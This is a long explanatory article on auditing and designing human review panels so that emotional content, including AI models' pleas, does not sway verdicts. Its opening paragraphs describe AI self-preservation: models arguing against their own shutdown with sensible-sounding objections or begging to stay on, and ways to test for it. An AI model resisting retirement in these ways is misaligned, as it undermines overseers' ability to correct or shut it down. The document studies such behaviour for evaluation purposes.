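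A model can appeal to reviewers without sounding emotional. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a kind of shutdown avoidance in which a model raises sensible-sounding objections, such as the risks of a transition or the loss of institutional memory. A panel that screened out only emotional language would miss these objections. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) addresses this by telling graders to ignore a reply's tone and warmth and judge what the reply is meant to do about the shutdown.

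A model's practical objections to being retired are sometimes correct. Replacing a system that a hospital depends on can be risky, and a panel that dismissed the warning because of its source could harm patients. To test for bias, the panel could give the model the same facts about two planned retirements, its own and that of an unrelated piece of software. If the model warns about transition risks only in its own case, its advice is probably biased. The panel should still check the warnings, since they could be correct anyway.

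### Is sympathy for an AI a mistake?

On one reading, sympathy for an AI system is simply a mistake. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters who face death usually plead for their lives, so we would expect a model to plead whether or not it felt anything. The experiments with Nao show how easily people can make this mistake, since the robot's expression of fear was scripted and an experimenter was controlling it from another room. "The robots of today do not care," Bartneck told Popular Science, though he was talking about machines much simpler than current language models.

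On the other reading, a system might have interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. Some concern would then be appropriate, and a reviewer who felt nothing at a plea could be the one making the mistake. Anthropic lists the possibility that models have interests among its reasons for taking care when retiring them, and calls it the most speculative of those reasons. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that the company also gave its model Claude Mythos 20 hours of psychiatry.

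A plea is weak evidence about whether a model has interests. Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, and that models with interests would plead in 60% of such tests and models without them in 50%. Hearing a plea should then raise the estimate to only about 12%, and calm acceptance should lower it to only about 8%. These figures are invented, but the estimate will barely move whenever both kinds of model would behave in much the same way.

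Training makes a model's statements even harder to interpret. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. A developer could train a model to plead or to sound content, so neither behavior would tell a panel much about whether the model has interests that could be harmed. Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's internal workings, and people disagree about what would count.

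A panel can decide whether to switch a model off without first settling whether it has interests, because whether it is dangerous is a separate question. Doctors isolate patients with dangerous infections, whose interests nobody doubts, and try to make the isolation bearable. Similarly, a panel could decide on a shutdown from the evidence of danger, then consider how to carry it out.

Sympathy is most useful at that second stage, because some precautions are easy to take. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could run a retired model again. It has also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it has not committed to acting on the answers. If the weights are kept, a panel can reverse a mistaken decision to switch a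 model off, but it may not be able to undo the harm from leaving a dangerous one running. Leaving a model running may also be unkind, since a system capable of suffering might suffer while it runs.

A plea can also count against the model. If a test checks whether a system accepts being switched off, a transcript in which it begs to stay on is evidence that it doesn't. A reviewer who passed the model out of sympathy would be passing it because of the behaviour the test was meant to catch.

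## Measuring the effect in a review panel

The effects of emotional content vary so much between people and materials that a manager needs to audit the panel itself, using matched pairs without letting reviewers know which items are part of the test. The example audit here uses medical answers like the one about paracetamol, and its figures are invented.

### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses one criterion and writes down how to judge whether an answer meets it. Here the criterion is factual accuracy, since "overall helpfulness" would be too broad. An answer is faulty if the dose it gives exceeds the published limit.

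The auditor then collects roughly equal numbers of faulty and sound answers. Chen and colleagues tested only fallacious arguments, so their experiment couldn't separate leniency from poor discrimination. An auditor who plants the errors knows exactly where they are. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, built a set of deliberately flawed answers to test crowd workers, experts and language models. The errors should resemble ones the chatbot really makes, since reviewers would catch an obvious error, such as an absurd dose, whatever the tone.

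For each answer, the auditor writes an emotional version by adding a few sentences without changing the original words. Faulty and sound answers need the same kinds of story, or reviewers could learn to associate stories about grieving daughters with wrong doses. The daughter's story would need editing before use in an audit, because it mentions that she kept her father to eight tablets, and a wary reviewer might take that number as a hint.

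People outside the panel then compare the two versions of each answer and mark any change in the dose, the evidence or how certain the answer sounds. The auditor will probably have to discard some pairs, since about one in ten of the rewrites that Chen and colleagues checked had lost the original fallacy. The checkers also report what they felt. Those rewrites contained more emotional appeal than the originals in 94% of cases, but in 74% the emotion that people saw in the text was not the intended one. In the main experiment, readers reported feeling any emotion in only about half of their judgements. An auditor who skips this step may conclude that a panel resists emotion when the stories evoked little.

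### Assigning the versions

A computer randomly assigns each reviewer either the plain or the emotional version of each answer, never both. One reviewer might judge the plain answer about paracetamol and the emotional one about ibuprofen, while another judges the reverse. Every reviewer judges some answers of each kind, so an unusually strict reviewer affects both averages about equally. The test answers go into the normal queue in random order.

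Confirming that the test can detect a bias also helps. *Style over Substance?* (2026) did this in an audit of AI systems that review scientific papers, comparing papers rewritten in native-sounding and non-native-sounding English. With the ordinary prompt, the AI reviewers preferred the native version in 17% of comparisons and the non-native version in 21%. With a prompt that told them to give weight to linguistic style, they preferred the native version 4.3 times as often as the non-native one. The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that the test can detect a bias. An auditor of human reviewers could ask a few colleagues to favour touching answers, then check that the analysis detects this.

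### Separating leniency from discrimination

Suppose the panel produces the following results, where flagging an answer means marking it as faulty.

| Version | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Emotional | 65% | 8% | 1.79 | 0.51 |

With the stories added, the panel misses 15 more of every 100 faulty answers and wrongly flags two fewer of every 100 sound ones. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones, or both. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is, and that the reviewer flags the answer if that impression exceeds a cut-off. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for faulty answers and one for sound ones.

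Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The other measure, c, or criterion location, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those centres. "Criterion" here means the cut-off, not the property under review. A higher c means a more lenient panel.

d′ = z(faulty flagged) − z(sound flagged)

c = −½ × [z(faulty flagged) + z(sound flagged)]

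The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 10% becomes −1.282. For the plain versions, d′ is 0.842 + 1.282 = 2.12, and c is −½ × (0.842 − 1.282) = 0.22. For the emotional versions, z is 0.385 for the faulty answers and −1.405 for the sound ones, so d′ falls to 1.79 and c rises to 0.51. The lower d′ means the panel is worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones, and the higher c means it is more lenient.

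If leniency alone had changed, with c rising to 0.51 and d′ staying at 2.12, the panel would have flagged 71% of the faulty answers and 6% of the sound ones. The manager could tell reviewers to be stricter until they again caught 80% of the faulty emotional answers, but because d′ had fallen to 1.79, they would then wrongly flag about 17% of the sound ones, compared with 10% for plain answers.

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a panel misses more faults in answers with emotional stories. If only 5% of the answers in the normal queue are faulty, the panel gives the right verdict on 89.5% of plain answers and 90.7% of emotional ones. Its accuracy is slightly higher on the emotional answers because it raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses 35% of the faults in those answers, compared with 20% in plain ones.

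These calculations assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change even when reviewers only move their cut-off. The auditor can check this assumption by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, because each level of confidence acts as another cut-off.

### How many verdicts an audit needs

To detect a change in the share of faulty answers that reviewers flag, from p₁ to p₂, the auditor needs about this many independent verdicts on faulty answers for each version:

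n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 verdicts per version. Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 135 verdicts per version, and detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,100.

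Verdicts from the same reviewer aren't independent, because some reviewers flag much more than others. The auditor can allow for this with the Kish design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for groups of raters who share working conditions. It multiplies the required number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so 290 becomes about 570. This increase applies if each reviewer sees only one kind of version. Showing every reviewer both kinds removes much of it, though reviewers will still differ in how strongly stories affect them.

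The number of stories also matters. An auditor who collects 290 verdicts on five stories learns a lot about those five, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's wide prediction intervals suggest that a sixth could have the opposite effect.

Detecting a fall in discrimination takes far more data than detecting a rise in leniency. With the figures in the table, the auditor would need about 230 verdicts of each kind (plain faulty, plain sound, emotional faulty, emotional sound) to detect the change in c, but about 700 of each to detect the change in d′. If the verdicts were independent, 70 reviewers judging 40 answers each would be enough for both. With 290 of each kind, the auditor would usually detect the rise in leniency but would probably miss the fall in d′, and might then wrongly conclude that stricter instructions would solve the problem.

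### Looking for the effect in existing votes

A team that already has thousands of comparisons can look for signs of the effect without running a new test. It adds a term for tone to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise explains each vote by the difference in reward alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ × (tone of A − tone of B))

If tone is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one, γ is the amount warmth adds to an answer's reward. In the earlier example, where half the raters added 0.8 to the warm answer, a regression that separated tone from quality perfectly would give a γ of about 0.4.

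Public leaderboards use this method on a large scale. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied it to a website, now called Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They added terms for answer length, headers, lists and bold text. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so that a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has shown style-adjusted rankings by default since May 2025.

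LMArena added emotional tone to its analysis in April 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But in a regression that also accounted for style and for which models wrote the answers, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the 64% win rate may therefore reflect other features of cheerful answers, or the general quality of the models that write them.

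Neither figure is an emotional shift, because users vote for whichever answer they prefer overall, and a pleasant tone is a legitimate reason to prefer one. Even with a narrow criterion, the effect of tone can be confused with the effect of correctness. On a leaderboard, r is usually a score for the whole model, so it doesn't capture whether a particular answer was right. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a wrong answer to a puzzle, in which a chatbot tells the user that a girl with one sister has seven. Its example of a very negative tone is a correct reply that dismisses as nonsense a question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. If many negative answers are also wrong, the regression's estimate of the effect of tone will include votes they lost because of their mistakes.

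The user's request can also make the results misleading. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does.

The effects of features that tend to occur together are also hard to separate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a website run by the French government. Each standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the model. This fell to 19% when the researchers added other formatting and to 11% when they also added length and language. Emoji were associated with slightly higher odds of winning in the French data but with almost no difference in LMArena's.

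Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may also be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove real quality. They recommend publishing both rankings and treating the difference as a test of how sensitive the results are.

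A team with fewer votes may not get a usable estimate. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, for example, the 95% interval for the length coefficient ran from −0.04 to 0.37. An estimate from one task also may not apply to another. Arena went back to unadjusted rankings for web search in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena has since begun to measure errors directly. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks, after labelling more than 1.3 million claims from text conversations. It found only a weak positive correlation between how much people preferred a model and how factual the model was. A review team could have checkers mark errors in a random sample of past comparisons, then see whether wrong answers win more often when they are warm. The result would still be a correlation, so it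 would be most useful for deciding which matched pairs to build. Li and colleagues describe their own analysis as observational and say they hope to run randomised trials.

### Consistency checks

A manager may also want to know whether reviewers would give the same verdict twice. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four checks.

| Check | What the auditor does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
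|---|---|---|
| Over time | Repeats an item in a later session | The reviewer has no real preference |
| Wording | Rewords an item without changing its meaning | The verdict depends on what the wording brings to mind |
| Order | Swaps the positions of two answers | The reviewer is choosing by position or making little effort |
| Across items | Uses several items that test the same value | The reviewer has no settled position on that value |

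Pairs that should get different verdicts are also useful. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues identified four pairs of similar prompts in which one was more harmful than the other. In 8% of 392 cases, a rater rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. These raters missed a real difference, whereas those who gave very different scores to reworded prompts had responded to an irrelevant one.

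Consistency checks can't replace matched pairs, but they show how much verdicts vary even without an added story. Suppose reviewers change their verdict on 12% of the plain answers they see again a month later, and on 18% when the second copy has a story added. Only the extra six points could come from the story, but an auditor without the first figure might attribute all 18 to it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can be informative, so the check doesn't require many extra reviews.

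### Auditing the rater's state

Matched pairs measure reactions to the item, but a rater's strain or mood could affect verdicts on every item in a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for their hypothesis that strained raters reward emotional validation. Outsiders can carry it out because it examines a finished model's answers. The auditor writes 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups:

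- grief, abuse or traumatic loss
- loneliness or the end of a relationship
- neutral requests for information
- borderline cases where a model might either offer support or refuse for safety reasons.

The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model, then does the same without the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Software measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings. It also counts the sentences that validate, V, and those that redirect the user towards advice or help, R, and calculates (V + 1)/(R + 1). An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3.

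If strained raters have shaped the model, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect high scores on the prompts about distress and ordinary scores on the neutral ones. If the developer simply trained the model to be friendly, they expect a similar rise on all the prompts. But a sensible developer would also want more comfort for a grieving user than for someone asking about train times, which weakens this contrast. Their planned pilot will compare three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 and test only whether the measurements work. They accept that even a clear pattern wouldn't show that raters' strain had caused it.

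A company with records of individual raters' work can test the hypothesis more directly, using session length and the share of distressing prompts as signs of strain. But raters who see more distressing prompts may also be comparing different kinds of answers. A fairer test would give every rater the same block of comparisons, randomly placed before or after the distressing part of their normal queue, without adding to their upsetting work. Checking the reward model against labels held back from training would not reveal the bias if the same strained raters had produced those labels.

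### How an audit goes wrong

Even a careful emotional rewrite also makes the answer longer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, readers tended to name fallacies more accurately when the rewrite had added more words, perhaps because the shorter rewrites put emotional words into the argument itself. The auditor can separate the effects of length and emotion with a third version that adds dull sentences of the same length, such as a history of the tablet's packaging. The difference in results between the emotional and dull versions is the effect of the emotional content. Shi and colleagues included the original replies in their training experiment for a similar reason.

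Reviewers may also guess the purpose of the test. Someone who reads about six grieving relatives in an afternoon will suspect something and may start marking touching answers down, which would hide the effect or reverse it. The auditor can vary the stories, spread them over several weeks and keep them to a few per cent of the queue. Reviewers should know from the start that their work includes test items, but not what the current ones are testing. Afterwards, the auditor can ask them what they thought the test was for and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently.

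Measuring the stories' influence on reviewers requires comparing their verdicts. If asked, reviewers may leave that influence out of their accounts, as with the judges in the war-crimes experiment.

An auditor who tries enough analyses will find an effect by chance. Testing six emotions on two outcomes gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the twelve tests are independent and no effect exists (1 − 0.95¹²), so the auditor should choose the main comparison before seeing any verdicts. A the same time, finding no clear difference doesn't rule out a real effect. If reviewers flag 80% of the plain faulty answers and 78% of the emotional ones, with 290 independent verdicts on each, the true fall could still be almost nine percentage points. The auditor should report the range of plausible falls instead of telling the manager that the panel is immune.

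## Designing the review to reduce the effect

A manager whose audit finds an emotional shift can consider the measures below, listed in the order a designer meets them, from what reviewers see to who reads after them. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people reviewing AI, so most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, content moderators and crowd workers. Several are still cheap enough to try, as long as the manager repeats the audit afterwards.

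### Toning down pictures

A designer can start by weakening the emotional content while keeping the information. Jessica Salerno, a psychologist at Arizona State University, tried this with photographs of a murder victim. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises her two experiments, which had 193 and 354 participants. Every participant received the trial evidence, including a description of the victim's injuries, and saw some neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs, either in colour or in black and white.

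ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* reports that people who saw gruesome photographs in colour were 2.5 times as likely to convict as people who saw none, and 1.5 times as likely as people who saw them in black and white. The black-and-white photographs had no detectable effect. Colour seemed to matter because it aroused more disgust. When Salerno testified about the findings in an Oregon case, the judge admitted only black-and-white photographs.

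In the second experiment, the gap between colour and black and white was only marginally significant. Salerno also varied the strength of the defence's case. Without gruesome photographs, people voted guilty less often when the defence was strong, as they should. Gruesome photographs, whether in colour or black and white, weakened that response among people who are more aware of their bodily sensations. Removing the colour may therefore reduce jurors' general readiness to convict without restoring their ability to tell a strong defence from a weak one.

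Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, found no benefit from showing photographs in black and white. Their 211 mock jurors read about a driver who lost a leg when a guardrail pierced his car. Those who saw the severed leg in black and white did not differ detectably in their emotions or verdicts from those who saw it in colour.

Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact in Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring in a live review queue. According to Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, greyscale improved the mood of these Google reviewers, who still flagged the most violent images effectively, but blurring irritated them. Das and colleagues compared six displays by having crowd workers sort images as sexual, violent or safe.

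| Display | Accuracy compared with the plain image | Workers who said the job would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 27 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, with a slider to reduce it | 4.5 points lower (could be chance) | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear a patch permanently | 1.6 points lower (could be chance) | 51% |
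| Strong blur, hover to clear a patch briefly | 0.4 points higher (could be chance) | 18% |

Hovering protected the workers about as well as the fixed strong blur did, with no detectable loss of accuracy or speed. But each worker judged only nine images, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found a similar trade-off. Full blurring reduced negative feelings by 26% but made images much harder to interpret, and a filter that turned photographs into drawings best balanced the two.

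The blurring and greyscale studies were designed to protect workers and did not test whether calmer reviewers are less swayed by irrelevant content. A team reviewing an image generator could reasonably make hover-to-reveal the default for the reviewers' sake. It should let them restore the colour whenever the criterion depends on it, such as when deciding whether a stain is blood.

### Rewriting text neutrally

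Text is harder to tone down, because its emotional force comes from the meaning of the words. In *The Influence of Gruesome Verbal Evidence on Mock Juror Verdicts*, 34.4% of mock jurors who received gruesome evidence convicted the defendant, compared with 13.9% of those who did not, although the evidence of guilt was the same. However, the Australian experiment described earlier found no effect of gruesome descriptions on verdicts.

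*HateBuffer*, the software that softens hate speech, provides the best test of rewriting. Eighty people, 11 of whom had some moderating experience, each judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the comments as written. For a second group, the software hid the target of each comment behind a grey box. For a third, it replaced offensive phrases with milder ones, so that Korea's "downfall" became its "embarrassing moment". The fourth group got both changes and could click to see the original.

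People who saw comments reworded to be milder rated the hateful ones as less severe, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.9. They correctly decided whether to delete or keep a comment 75–80% of the time, about as often as people who saw the originals. With only 20 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a large change. Milder wording could lead people to delete anywhere from 12 percentage points fewer of the hateful comments to 22 points more. It also increased the time people took to review the whole batch from 18 minutes to 26, and had no detectable benefit for mood or fatigue.

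Whether the lower severity ratings count as a success depends on what the reviewer is asked to judge. They do no harm if the reviewer only has to say whether a comment attacks a group of people. But if the reviewer has to rate how hurtful the comment is, the software has changed what is being rated.

The group that could click to see the original deleted 71% of the hateful comments, more than any other group, compared with 62% for people who saw everything as written. But since half the comments were harmless, the accuracy figures imply that the first group also deleted about 13% of the harmless ones, compared with 4% for the second. The software seems to have made people in the first group stricter, with no sign that they became better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

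Rewriting a transcript can also remove the fault under review. *HateBuffer* used a dataset in which people had already marked the offensive phrases, and selected the most faithful paraphrases by hand. A team reviewing new transcripts has neither advantage. Suppose a chatbot tells an exhausted carer, "You've suffered enough, so let yourself take twelve." A neutral version might read "The chatbot advised taking twelve tablets," which keeps the dose but drops the pressure, while "The chatbot gave dosing advice" drops both.

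Collapsing passages is safer than rewording them. The reviewer first reads the model's words on the point at issue, then expands the rest of the conversation before giving a verdict. This takes a few clicks and some preparation. It is untested on transcripts, and it could temporarily mislead a reviewer if a hidden earlier passage changes the meaning of the visible one.

### Recording findings before an overall score

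The designer next has to set the criterion and decide what reviewers write down. If reviewers start with an overall score, the feeling behind it can determine all their other ratings. Having to quote the highest dose in the answer and copy out the published limit leaves much less room for this. Das and colleagues used a simple version of this approach, asking workers what an image showed before asking whether they would allow it on Facebook, to separate classification from opinion. They didn't compare this with asking for the decision alone, so their study doesn't show how much it helped.

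Emotion can still affect itemised findings. Salerno and Phalen asked their mock jurors how far they agreed with ten claims unrelated to the injury, such as that the manufacturer knew a part was unsafe. Seeing the severed leg increased jurors' disgust, and jurors who felt more disgust agreed more with the injured driver's claims and less with the manufacturer's. In *The Influence of Gruesome Verbal Evidence on Mock Juror Verdicts*, gruesome facts likewise made one piece of evidence seem more incriminating.

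The order of the questions may explain part of Salerno and Phalen's result. Their article lists the verdict before the ten claims. If the participants answered in that order, some may have adjusted their view of the evidence to fit their verdict. That would be a reason to collect reviewers' findings before their verdict. The claims were also matters of judgement, and feelings can influence a judgement more easily than a quotation. "Quote the highest dose" is therefore a better review item than "How careful was the answer?"

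Adding the items together can bring the problem back. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to users about to make a rash decision. A separate model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on eight items. Four covered encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and the other four covered warnings, which counted in reverse. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The average score rose by 12.9 points when users expressed distress. A reply that went from the lowest to the highest mark on supportive tone alone would gain 12.5 points.

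Tone can't be the whole explanation, because scores for two of the models rose by about 20 points or more. But a kinder tone towards a distressed user may be appropriate, and the total score combines it with weaker warnings. A review team should keep the items separate and base the verdict only on those that belong to the criterion.

Itemised scoring is common in AI evaluation, but whether it reduces emotional shifts in judgement is untested. It takes time, and reviewers may stop looking for faults that the form doesn't list, so the form needs an open box for anything else that troubles them. The manager should also tell reviewers before they start that they will have to justify their findings, because in the studies that Kunda reviewed, accountability helped only when people knew about it in advance.

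### Separating the tester from the judge

A red-teamer who has spent an hour provoking a model has reason to feel hurt, proud or guilty about its replies, while someone who reads the transcript later has less at stake. The later reader may also be harder to persuade, but the evidence for this is indirect because Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with short messages, not with transcripts.

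In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should assign oversight roles explicitly and spread them over several people. An operator might watch individual outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. They offer a framework but don't test whether separate roles lead to better verdicts. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A separate judge would be in that position if they couldn't ask for a missing log or if the tester could overrule their verdict.

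Having someone other than the tester judge the results takes a second person's time. The judge also lacks what the tester knows, such as which earlier attempts failed and whether a reply that looks like a slip has already appeared five times. A handover note can supply this, but it can also pass on the tester's feelings, and a line like "It betrayed her" steers the judge toward a conclusion. A form with fixed fields for the goal, the settings and the number of attempts leaves less room for such language.

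A red team can test the effect of role separation on its own labels with little extra work. The tester who ran a session and a colleague each label the transcript, and the manager compares their labels across many sessions. If testers consistently rate their own sessions as more or less harmful than their colleagues do, involvement is affecting the labels. The comparison doesn't show which label is right, and it won't reveal the effect of anything that moves both readers, such as a sad story in the transcript.

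### Second verdicts and group discussion

Many teams would respond to an unreliable verdict by asking more people. This helps with errors that differ between reviewers. Suppose that reviewer i's score is

score_i = quality + b + e_i

where b is a shift that all the reviewers share and e_i is that reviewer's own error. Averaging n independent reviewers shrinks the typical size of the second error by a factor of √n, but leaves b exactly as it was.

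Shin and colleagues report an example of a shared offset. Two of the researchers, working separately and without knowing which condition a reply came from, scored 72 of the replies. They ranked the replies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, and both gave scores about 24 points higher than the language model did. Averaging the two people's scores would not remove that gap, and their close agreement doesn't show whether they or the model had the right level. The offset matters little when comparing two sets of replies, because it cancels out, but it could change many verdicts when there is a fixed pass mark.

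A majority vote can enlarge a shift in judgment that reviewers share. In an invented example, each reviewer has a 60% chance of flagging a faulty answer when it is plain and a 45% chance when it comes with a story.

| Independent reviewers voting | Majority flags the plain version | Majority flags the emotional version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The story moves each reviewer from slightly more likely than not to flag the answer to slightly less likely, so a large panel that decides by majority will almost certainly pass it. A better rule is to have two reviewers read each answer independently and to send it for a further check if either flags it. In the audit example from the previous section, a single reviewer caught 80% of plain faulty answers and 65% of emotional ones. Two independent reviewers would catch 96% and 88%, so the gap would fall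 from 15 points to about 8. They would also send on 15–19% of the sound answers instead of 8–10%. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who respond to the same story will tend to miss the same faults.

Group discussion might remove a shared bias if one person notices that the story is irrelevant and says so, but it might also spread the feelings of whoever speaks first. In their study of American juries, Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually won, which suggests that discussion often confirms the opinions people already hold. The American Bar Foundation's *The Probative Versus Prejudicial Effect of Gruesome Photographs in Court* describes a project that tests deliberation, black-and-white photographs, and instructions to jurors as safeguards.

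A team can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion if reviewers record their verdicts privately and then discuss only the transcripts on which they disagree, starting from the quoted lines. The main drawback is that nobody discusses a transcript that everyone passed because of its story. Showing the two reviewers different versions of a transcript, such as the full conversation and a folded version, should make them less likely to be swayed in the same way, though this is also untested.

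### Telling reviewers what to attend to

A manager can instruct reviewers to disregard their feelings or give them a question about accuracy to answer. To disregard a feeling, a reviewer has to know how far it has moved their judgement, and people are poor at knowing this. They may also overcorrect, as some of the South Korean students who red-teamed a chatbot may have done. There is little direct evidence on whether such instructions work for gruesome photographs. ASU News reports that Salerno received a grant to study the question, and research on it was still in progress when Salerno and Phalen published their experiment.

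An accuracy prompt gives the reviewer a specific task. The best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' second experiment, in which having moderators first rate headlines for accuracy seemed to stop repetition from making false ones more believable. Having to rate each headline is a much stronger prompt than reading a line at the top of the guidelines. The experiment tested repetition, not emotion, so applying its result to the grieving daughter is a guess. Absorption in a story can also make people neglect an assigned task, as it did for Green and Brock's students who forgot to look for difficult words.

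The two approaches should be tested directly on reviewers of AI. The manager could assign sessions at random to one of three forms. The first has no extra wording, the second tells reviewers to set their feelings aside, and the third requires them to write down the highest dose and the published limit before they enter a verdict. All three groups would judge plain and emotional versions of faulty and sound answers. If reviewers using the second form flag more of the emotional answers whether or not they are faulty, the instruction has only made them harsher. The third form ought to help reviewers tell faulty answers from sound ones. It would add perhaps half a minute per answer, and it only suits criteria that reduce to a question of fact.

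Moods that reviewers bring with them may need a different reminder. Reviewers who note at the start of a session that they slept badly or have just read something upsetting might discount their mood, as Schwarz and Clore's sad students did when they could attribute theirs to the room. Writing the note takes seconds, but this method has not been tested on reviewers of any kind.

### Shift length, rotation and delay

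Mood can fall quickly during upsetting work. In *HateBuffer*, participants who saw unaltered comments finished in about 18 minutes, and in that time their balance of good and bad feelings dropped from 12 to 2 on a scale from −24 to 24. The study didn't test whether verdicts changed as mood fell, so managers can't use the result to decide how long a shift should last. But it suggests that a break after three hours comes late for keeping reviewers' mood steady.

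How people spend their breaks may matter less than managers hope. *HateBuffer* describes one study in which pleasant videos reduced negative feelings among people labelling footage of car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating abusive text. Limits on hours are easier to justify by the distress moderators report than by any measured gain in accuracy.

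Randomizing the order of transcripts is a protection that takes less effort. If reviewers read all of one model's transcripts on a Friday afternoon, their tiredness affects that model's score. Shuffling the queue spreads the effect across all the models, which makes the comparison between them fairer but doesn't improve individual verdicts. The manager can also avoid long runs of distressing items, although a fixed pattern would let reviewers guess what is coming.

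Rotating reviewers between categories of material limits their exposure, but it also gives them less experience with each category. Someone who switches between medical advice and threats of violence every week may never learn to judge either well. Rotated reviewers may also react more strongly to material that regular reviewers have grown used to, and it isn't obvious whose verdicts are better. Giving new and long-serving reviewers some of the same items would at least show how much their verdicts differ.

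Delay helps most with strong feelings that fade overnight, such as anger after an incident report. It helps less with persuasion, since more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A panel that waits should reopen the log before voting, because its members may remember the story better than the evidence. If a shutdown is urgent, the panel can switch the model off provisionally and make the lasting decision a few days later, though this causes the model's users some disruption.

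### A language model as second reader

A language model doesn't sleep badly or get tired after reading many transcripts, so it looks like a natural check on human feelings. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal in which federal judges had favoured the sympathetic defendant, and ran it 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and earlier ruling. GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no significant difference.

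This indifference to sympathy depended partly on the prompt. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of the judges' bias. In another version, they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. Its decisions still didn't vary with the defendant's character, but it stopped following the earlier ruling, which was relevant evidence.

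Posner and Saran also tested four other models that could take in all the documents, running each at two settings for randomness. Three of the eight runs favoured the sympathetic defendant, as the judges had, one favoured the unsympathetic defendant and four showed no effect. The models may simply differ in how they respond to sympathetic details. Posner and Saran suggest instead that GPT-4o missed those details because it had received summaries of the longest documents, but by their own account the details appeared only in the agreed facts and the written arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

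Emotional context can also change what models advise. Shin and colleagues created users who wanted to quit a job to write full time, borrow to expand a small online shop, or emigrate without a plan. Each user gave the facts in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. The researchers collected 324 conversations with six commercial models and scored how strongly the model encouraged the user to go ahead.

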